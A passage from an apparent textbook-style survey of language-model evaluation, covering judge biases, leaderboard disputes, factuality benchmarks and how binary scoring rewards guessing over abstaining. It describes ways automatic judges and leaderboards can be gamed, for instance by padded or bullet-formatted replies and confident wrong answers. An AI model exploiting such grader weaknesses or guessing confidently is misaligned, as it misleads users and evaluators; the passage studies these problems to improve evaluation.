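| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena | GPT-4 | Comparison with a reply from another version of GPT-4 |

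MT-Bench's second turn depends on the first. For example, after writing a post about Hawaii, the model has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that the tested model's reply is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) reports that Arena-Hard's creators found their benchmark matched the votes of Chatbot Arena's visitors better than other common automatic benchmarks did.

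### What agreement with people proves

The case for using models as judges rests largely on a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' replies to the MT-Bench questions. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 81% of the time. When people had disagreed with GPT-4, they still found its reasoning acceptable in 75% of cases.

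These percentages leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the replies were swapped. When both are included, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. It is easy to tell that GPT-4 writes better replies than a LLaMA base model, but developers usually want to compare two versions of their own model that are almost equally good.

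Newer judges don't score much above these figures. With a plain prompt, the five models that Soumik tested matched human verdicts in 58% to 66% of 400 MT-Bench comparisons, ties included. No judge could agree with everyone, because people often disagree with each other.

High agreement also doesn't show that the verdicts are correct. If people and GPT-4 both like long, tidy replies, they will both prefer one even when it is wrong. A judge can agree with people on most ordinary pairs and still have a weakness that developers can exploit when they train for a high score.

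### Order

We can test for order bias by showing the judge the same two replies twice, the second time in reverse order. If it picks whichever reply comes first both times, its verdict depended on position.

Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 80 pairs of very similar replies, all written by GPT-3.5, with each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 52 pairs, chose whichever reply came first on 24, and chose whichever came second on 4. If its verdicts were inconsistent only because the replies were too close to call, we would expect it to favor the first and second positions about equally often. Claude v1 chose whichever reply came first 75% of the time.

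Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, present a much larger test called JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases and 18 judges. It starts with pairs of replies where people have chosen the better one. For order bias, the judge sees each pair twice, with the better reply first and then second. Of 500 pairs, Qwen3 8B got 432 right when the better reply came first, but changed its verdict on about 198 of these after the swap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 398 right and changed its verdict on about 38 of them.

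For biases such as length and tone, a language model rewrites both replies so that only the worse one has the tempting feature. A second model checks that the better reply is still better. The benchmark then reports how many of the judge's originally correct verdicts become wrong. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Judge | Order | Length | Formatting | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
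| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.8 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| Prometheus 7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 30.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 |

The percentages overstate the bias of the better judges because they count changes in only one direction. Over all 12 biases, 384 of Claude's verdicts went from right to wrong, but 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts went from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

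Soumik found almost no order bias in five judges and concludes that it is now negligible, but the test used two identical replies, which a judge can easily call a tie. The 2023 judges also called identical replies a tie, yet they had strong order bias when the replies differed slightly. Another of Soumik's results suggests that order still matters. On LLMBar, a set of pairs where one reply is clearly better but the other looks attractive, GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of pairs in one order, but on only 62.3% in both orders. So for about 11% of pairs, its verdict was right in one order but not after the replies were swapped. This may be inconsistency rather than a preference for the first reply.

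### Length

An early test of length bias used replies that contained a numbered list. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original. As judges, Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 chose the padded reply over the original 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time.

Current judge models differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter replies, and in how strongly. Soumik padded replies to almost three times their length without adding facts, then measured bias as the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one. Bias was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter reply, at −0.12. When the short reply was a full answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose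 the complete one at least 88% of the time. Length bias is hard to correct for because longer replies are sometimes better.

A developer could raise a model's AlpacaEval score just by making its replies longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with itself, which by definition gives a win rate of 50%. Asking the model for concise answers lowered its win rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

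Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' replies were equally long. They fit a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ( quality + φ × tanh(d / s) + difficulty )

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and the three terms represent different reasons for winning:

- *Quality* is a constant for the tested model compared with the baseline.
- The middle term represents length. The difference in length is d, its typical size is s, and φ measures how much length sways the judge when it assesses this model. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth.
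- *Difficulty* allows for some instructions being harder for one model than the other.

The length-controlled win rate is the average win probability over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model has a quality term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8, and its reply is longer than the baseline's by the typical amount, which makes the tanh factor tanh(1), or 0.76. Ignoring difficulty, the formula gives a win probability of σ(−0.4 + 0.61), or 55%. Without the length term it gives σ(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was favored only because its reply was longer.

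With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one. The win rate of Claude 3 Opus, which wrote fairly short replies, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but with so few models the increase could be due to chance.

The corrected score can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved one model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Dubois and colleagues limited how large φ can become to prevent developers from cutting off a model's bad replies so that the formula would attribute the losses to shortness. The correction also treats length as irrelevant, so it can penalize a reply that is longer because it is more complete.

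### Formatting and confident tone

In Soumik's experiments, formatting had the largest effect. The judges compared replies with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the bias towards the formatted version was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

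To check whether the formatted replies really were easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human estimate is rough because the sample is small, but the gap is large. A model that learned to use bullet points during SFT could therefore beat an equally good rival that writes in paragraphs.

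Confident wording has a smaller effect on strong judges. In an example from JudgeBiasBench, one reply is that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, and the other is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." Making the worse reply more assertive and the better one more hesitant overturned 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, but 68.4% of those by Prometheus 7B, a small model trained to judge. Preference training with a judge so easily swayed could worsen a chat model's overconfidence.

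### A judge's own family

It is harder to tell whether model judges favour replies from their own family of models, because those replies may actually be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude v1 about 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They had too little data to draw a conclusion.

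The *CyclicJudge* scores allow a more recent comparison, since each of the five models judged itself and the others. GPT-5.2 gave its own MT-Bench replies the top score, 8.67 against 8.20 for the runner-up, Gemini 3 Flash, but none of the other four judges ranked it first. On MindEval, a test of conversations about mental health marked out of 5, four judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first. Its lead was between 0.16 and 0.77 points when other models judged and 1.45 when it judged itself. But Claude ranked Gemini above itself on MT-Bench, so models don't always favor their own replies.

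Zhu and colleagues point to another apparent case. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place on MT-Bench when it judged itself, although the panel as a whole ranked it last. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Qwen scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, differences no larger than the margin of error. It may have been unable to tell good replies from bad ones.

### Which corrections worked

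Soumik compared several ways of prompting the same judges. One gives the judge both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts differ. Another makes it reason step by step before answering. A third combines the two and adds the five-part rubric. The table shows how often the verdicts matched the human label on MT-Bench and the known right answer on LLMBar, in per cent:

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, reasoning |
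|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 |

The combined method helped three of the judges on MT-Bench and made little difference to the other two. With it, the cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than any of the larger models. Swapping the order appears to do harm on LLMBar mostly because of the scoring. Every LLMBar pair has a better reply, so a tie always counts as wrong, even when it correctly shows that the judge can't be trusted on that pair. Reasoning first was the safest choice across both tests, and it reduced formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. None of the methods reduced length bias in every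 judge.

Training can reduce a judge's bias further. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on comparisons in which the worse reply had a tempting feature, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. On JudgeBiasBench, the share of the judge's correct verdicts that were reversed by adding such a feature fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. Similar training without the tempting examples reduced it only to 20.7%. But the trained judge was right about 77.4% of the pairs with an added feature and only 72.1% of the original pairs. The feature had always been on the worse reply in training, so the judge may have learned to count it against a reply instead of ignoring it.

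Using several judges helps with biases they don't share. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the full panel of five judges provided the reference ranking of five models. Each method they compared with it used five verdicts per question. A single judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials. Choosing a judge at random each time reduced this to 33%, and rotating through all five reduced it to 20%. Rotation can't remove a bias the whole panel shares.

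A second model can also review the first one's reasoning. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a claim that most people had chosen B. Kimi K2.5 answered 87.5% of the questions with that hint correctly alone, but only 40% when it reviewed the reasoning of a Qwen model that had seen the same hint. The model that best resists a bias is therefore not always the best reviewer. Picking a reviewer to suit each type of hint raised accuracy from 80.5% to 88.4%, but the developer has to know which bias is present.

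Developers who have human verdicts can use them to correct several of a judge's biases at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the judge's stated confidence afterwards, without changing the judge itself. The method looks for groups of comparisons where that confidence is too high or too low, such as those where the first reply is much longer. Over five datasets, it raised agreement with the human verdicts by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It also reduced errors linked to order, length and model family more than methods such as averaging both orders or controlling for length. The gains were largest where the method had tens of thousands of human verdicts to learn from.

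Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, limit the influence of a judge's bias rather than remove it. They measure how much the judge's scores move when only the formatting changes, then shrink the scores towards each other and add random noise. The new scores correlated between 61% and 99% with the originals. The method prevents a developer from reading too much into small differences in score, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling which reply is good.

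### Disputes over public rankings

Human votes avoid some of these problems, but a public ranking also depends on how its operators run it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Chatbot Arena votes and found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish the score of only one. The researchers counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard.

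Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the models are identical, because each score is partly luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company that could hide the lower score would have gained four places. With that margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. A model with a 20-point lead wins only 53% of its matches. Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage, but the paper gives inconsistent estimates of its size, about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

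They had three other complaints:

- The site showed some companies' models far more often, so these companies collected more of the visitors' prompts. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.
- The operators had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can break the chain of comparisons that the ratings rely on.
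- Access to the data helps a company do well. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in an SFT mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed the feedback but disputed several claims. It promised to state openly that any company may test several versions before release, and to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. According to The Decoder, LMArena denied that entering many versions automatically gives an advantage, and stressed that it ranks only the released model. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, since a company can still use its private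 scores to choose which model to release.

Fresh votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but a company still benefits from trying out 27 genuinely different models on the Arena's own visitors and releasing the one those visitors like best. That model may well be more pleasant to use, so the practice isn't simply cheating. However, it favours companies with the resources to build many versions, and the public never learns how the unreleased versions did.

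Automatic rankings have a cruder weakness, as researchers have obtained high scores from model judges with replies that contained no useful information.

### Errors that nobody spots

Vicuna's reply about bonds, which GPT-4 called accurate, wrongly states that interest rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. Buying bonds raises their price, which tends to push interest rates down. GPT-4 was still right to prefer this reply, because LLaMA's hardly answered the question. A comparison only shows which of two replies the judge prefers, and both may be wrong.

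Scores from a model judge can also miss a large difference in knowledge. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations and raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95. Using their whole dataset, with 77 times as many tokens, raised the score only to 6.00. But on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the first version scored 37.3% and the second 47.1%. Human raters can miss such differences too, as did the crowd workers who approved of the ChatGPT imitations.

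A language model used as a judge sometimes misses errors in answers to problems it can solve itself. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 wrong answers to ten mathematics questions, presenting the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Having it work through the problem before judging reduced the failures to 6. Having it write its own answer without seeing the others, then use that answer as a reference, reduced them to 3.

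This remedy works only if the judge can answer the question. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs of replies in which one is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge that wrote its own answer first was right 56.57% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Newer models can answer more questions correctly, but so can the models they have to judge. Feuer and colleagues cite a theoretical result that a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of correct answers people have to supply, even with the best statistical correction.

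Correcting for order, length or tone does not supply missing knowledge. A panel of judges will agree on a false date if they all rate it as plausible, and a method that learns from human verdicts will also learn the raters' mistakes. If neither the judge nor the raters can tell whether a bridge's opening date is correct, someone has to look it up.

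## Checking replies against facts and explicit instructions

Checking facts and explicit instructions requires a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. If a reply says a bridge opened in 1931, we can compare the date with a reference answer or a trusted source, and if the user set a 100-word limit, a program can count the words. A factual test also needs a rule for scoring a model that declines to answer, and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two models.

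### Short questions with one right answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024, when older sets of factual questions such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions had become too easy for leading models. It has 4,326 questions, mostly about obscure facts, each with one short answer. A model judge compares each reply with the reference answer and marks the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. This is easier than judging open-ended replies, because the judge is given the answer.

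Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found many problems with the original SimpleQA questions. For example, 119 of them asked about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, almost a third had a date as the answer, and some reference answers were false. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the subjects and resolved conflicts between sources, leaving 1,000 questions. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. The old grading rejected a reply of 8,333, but the new grading accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one now counts as not attempted.

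To keep the test hard, the researchers favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. This probably lowers the scores of those models and closely related ones. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original test, and two Claude 4 models scored about 4 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, made by the researchers' company, scored 0.5 points higher, though it had also ranked first on the original.

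Models that can search the web get nearly everything right on SimpleQA Verified, so it tests memory only when search is off. Its questions are also more obscure than most of what people ask. FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), starts from questions that many users have shown interest in. Every answer must appear in Wikipedia, so the fact was probably in the model's training data.

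### A test that charges for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A language-model agent wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One question, reproduced in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asks what year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". The model being tested has no search or other tools, and its prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

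If c answers are correct, p partly correct and i incorrect, and the model abstains on a questions, its score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A partly correct answer earns zero points. For example, if the correct figure for the energy content of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partly correct. The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets zero.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i / (p + i + a), which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model that gives fewer wrong answers can therefore have a higher rate. For example, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that gets 10 right, gets 45 wrong and abstains on 45 has a rate of 50%.

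In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have come fourth. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of all the questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right but had the highest score, 4.8. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, got 16% right and about 22% wrong.

The leading models have improved a lot since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, but its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong.

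### Small models beside leading ones

The table gives results for several smaller models on the two versions of SimpleQA, each beside a leading model of the time. Haas and colleagues tested without search tools. The other figures come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which used default settings and describes no search tool. The companies don't publish these models' sizes. They sell the Mini, Nano and Lite models as smaller and cheaper versions, but some may have more than 10 billion parameters.

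| Model | Test and date | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | 10.2 | 32.0 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | 10.2 | 73.8 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (leading) | SimpleQA Verified, September 2025 | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
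| GPT-5 Mini | SimpleQA, April 2026 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | SimpleQA, April 2026 | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (leading) | SimpleQA, April 2026 | 71 | 28 | 1 |

GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the same accuracy, but Flash Lite gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro recalled far more than GPT-5 Mini but also gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, because it almost never abstained.

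SimpleQA's usual headline score is meant to account for abstention. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For GPT-5 Mini on the verified version, these are 17.3% and 42.8%, which gives a score of 24.6. Flash Lite scores 11.1 and Nano 14.4, so Nano gains a little from its caution.

### Long replies, claim by claim

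A biography can contain a dozen facts, so a single mark for the whole reply hides a lot. In 2023 Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which scores biographies in three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into short claims that each state one fact.
2. For each claim, a program retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it.
3. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the replies in which the model attempted an answer.

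Here is an invented reply about a real astronomer: "Annie Jump Cannon was an American astronomer. Born in Delaware in 1871, she studied at Vassar College, worked at the Harvard College Observatory and classified stars by their spectra. She died in 1950."

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| She was American | Yes |
| She was an astronomer | Yes |
| She was born in Delaware | Yes |
| She was born in 1871 | No, 1863 |
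| She studied at Vassar College | No, Wellesley College |
| She worked at the Harvard College Observatory | Yes |
| She classified stars by their spectra | Yes |
| She died in 1950 | No, 1941 |

Five of the eight claims are true, so the reply scores 62.5%. It would score 100% if the model left out the two dates and the college, or if it wrote only that Cannon was an American astronomer. FActScore measures the share of a reply's claims that are true, so a model can raise its score by saying less. That matters for results such as Kang and colleagues', where the share of true statements rose as the replies became vaguer.

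The score also depends on how the model splits the reply into claims. If "American astronomer" counts as one claim, four of seven are true, or 57%. Adding eight obvious truths would raise the original score to 13 out of 16, or 81%, without correcting anything. A true claim counts as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

Later methods deal with some of these problems. SAFE, which Google researchers published in 2024, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, drops claims that are irrelevant to the question and checks the rest with Google searches. The same researchers proposed a score that penalises omissions. If S claims are supported and N are not, and a reader would want about K true claims, then

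precision = S / (S + N)

recall = min(S / K, 1)

and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. With K = 8, the full reply about Cannon scores 62.5%. Dropping the three false claims raises this to 77%, but cutting the reply to "American astronomer" lowers it to 40%. Someone still has to choose K, which depends on how much detail the reader wants. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that can be checked, so it can handle replies that mix facts with opinion or advice.

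### What happened to TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (2021) uses 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions from their training text. Models of the time did, and the largest were generally the least truthful.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. According to Haas and colleagues, modern models have saturated it, meaning that their scores are too high to tell them apart. The questions and answers have been public for five years, so a model may have learned them in training. Developers also train models specifically to reject well-known misconceptions. A high score now shows that a model can handle famous misconceptions, but not that it would resist one it wasn't trained to reject, and even less that it won't make up facts such as dates.

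The score reflects more than a model's knowledge, since changing only the output layer can raise it a great deal. Under the original grading, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so a model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by declining every question. The original evaluation therefore also measured how informative the answers were.

### Instructions that a program can check

IFEval, which Google researchers published in 2023, has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. One prompt requires a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program counts the words and highlighted sections and checks for commas. A reply with 320 words, no commas and two highlighted sections follows two of the three instructions, or 67%. It fails under the stricter score, which counts a prompt only if the reply follows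 all its instructions.

The result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same answer. But the program doesn't check anything else about the reply. A summary full of false statements could pass, and so could one word repeated 300 times with three of the repetitions highlighted.

IFEval uses only 25 kinds of instruction, so developers can train on examples that closely resemble the test. The synthetic data in Tülu 3 raised its IFEval score considerably, but it's hard to tell how much of such a gain would carry over to unfamiliar instructions. IFBench tests this with 58 constraints unlike those in IFEval. Another successor, Multi-IF, adds other languages and more turns. The extra turns matter because a model may keep to a word limit in its first reply but exceed it by the third.

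### Why pre-training produces errors

The factual tests show how often models are wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, try to explain why. By "hallucination" they mean a plausible falsehood, and they argue that base models would produce some even if their training text contained no errors. They prove this by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is deciding whether a statement is valid:

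1. Make a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random picks from the set E of plausible errors.
2. Any language model can take this test. We count it as accepting a statement if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
3. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set. If the model accepts it, the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the rate at which the model writes errors as to its failure rate on the test.
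4. The model can also fail by rejecting valid statements, to which it gives very little probability. If the model is calibrated, it gives statements below the threshold about as much total probability as the training text does. Since little of this goes to the valid ones, most of it must go to errors.

The result is

error rate ≥ 2 × (failure rate on the test) − |V| / |E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text. Pre-training should make δ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of calibration relies on the same idea.

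When someone asks for a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the model fails on 10% of the test statements, the error rate of its written replies must be at least 19.5% minus δ.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it hasn't seen using an idea of Alan Turing's. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays in more text from the same source would be new to the model. A calibrated model gives birthdays as often as the text does, so it would have to make up about 20% of those it gives.

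The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N) / √N, where N is the number of training examples, so its guarantee is weaker for small datasets. This term lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, and to about 18% with 100 million.

The share of facts that appear only once in training is also just a lower limit on the error rate. Titles of books and papers usually appear many times, yet invented references are common. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models that represent the facts poorly. Small models, for example, can fail to retain facts that appeared many times in training.

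*Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework behind the birthday argument, which Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, has no separate notion of truth. In that framework, a statement counts as a fact only if the training documents could have contained it, so a true discovery would count as a hallucination. The 2025 proof allows any definition of an error but assumes that the training text contains no errors.

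None of this makes fabrication inevitable in a chat model. A program with a list of correct answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to any question they didn't cover, and never state a falsehood. Models can abstain when they are uncertain, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, but it is harder to explain why chat models so often answer anyway.

### Grading that rewards guessing

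Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday, guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average, so it is always a better strategy than abstaining. Since developers use test scores to choose between data, methods and finished models, they favour models that guess.

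"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score replies to real users out of 10. The scoring instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, which probably includes "I don't know".

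Results for two of OpenAI's own models show the effect. On SimpleQA, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5 Mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Their remedy is to make wrong answers cost something and to tell the model how much. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

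p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and since both sides contain −pt, this simplifies to p > t. So the penalty makes answering worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2 in one place.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. With t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and with t = 0.9 it is 9.

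### Telling models the penalty

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt states the scoring rule. They gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple method for reducing errors. The method has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagree.

Without a stated rule, the method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, however, the score for the same replies rose from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question. When the prompt stated the rule, the method helped all four models at every penalty. But at a penalty of zero, the researchers replaced abstention with a prompt that chose the better of the two answers, and this different procedure produced the gain in accuracy, which for Gemini was from 71% to 73%.

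GPT-5 Mini's results show how much a stated rule can change a model's behaviour. When the prompt told it to guess if unsure, the share of questions it left unanswered fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so the two models had about the same knowledge even before the rule was added.

Stating the penalty didn't make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models scored below zero without the error-reducing method, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A model can follow the rule only if it can roughly estimate its chance of being right. A stated threshold may not help much for small models whose confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

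### Objections and adoption

The researchers concede that real users rarely state a threshold, so a model could do well when penalties are explicit and still guess in ordinary conversation. Real errors also differ in how much harm they do. A model can also express uncertainty without abstaining, and "Probably the 1930s" can be more useful than either a wrong year or "I don't know".

The causal argument also has a gap. The experiment shows which method a developer would prefer under each scoring rule, but not that changing benchmarks makes the resulting models more honest. Kang and colleagues' experiments show that demonstrations alone can teach a model to guess, whatever benchmark the developer uses. Better scoring would give developers a reason to change those demonstrations, but would not itself change them.

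Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose publishing a calibration score beside each accuracy score, which they see as compatible with penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration and accuracy aren't interchangeable, since a model that gives only false answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, is perfectly calibrated.

Some developers and testers have started to penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience cites the 2025 paper as a reason for its design, and Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' main index, AA-Omniscience accuracy counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate for 5%, according to the machine-learning writer Raschka. These weights favour guessing less than they might appear to. If a model gets 40% of the questions right and 20% wrong, answering one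 more raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 54%.

SimpleQA's creators did not intend accuracy to be its headline figure, but it is still used that way. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

### An invented evaluation

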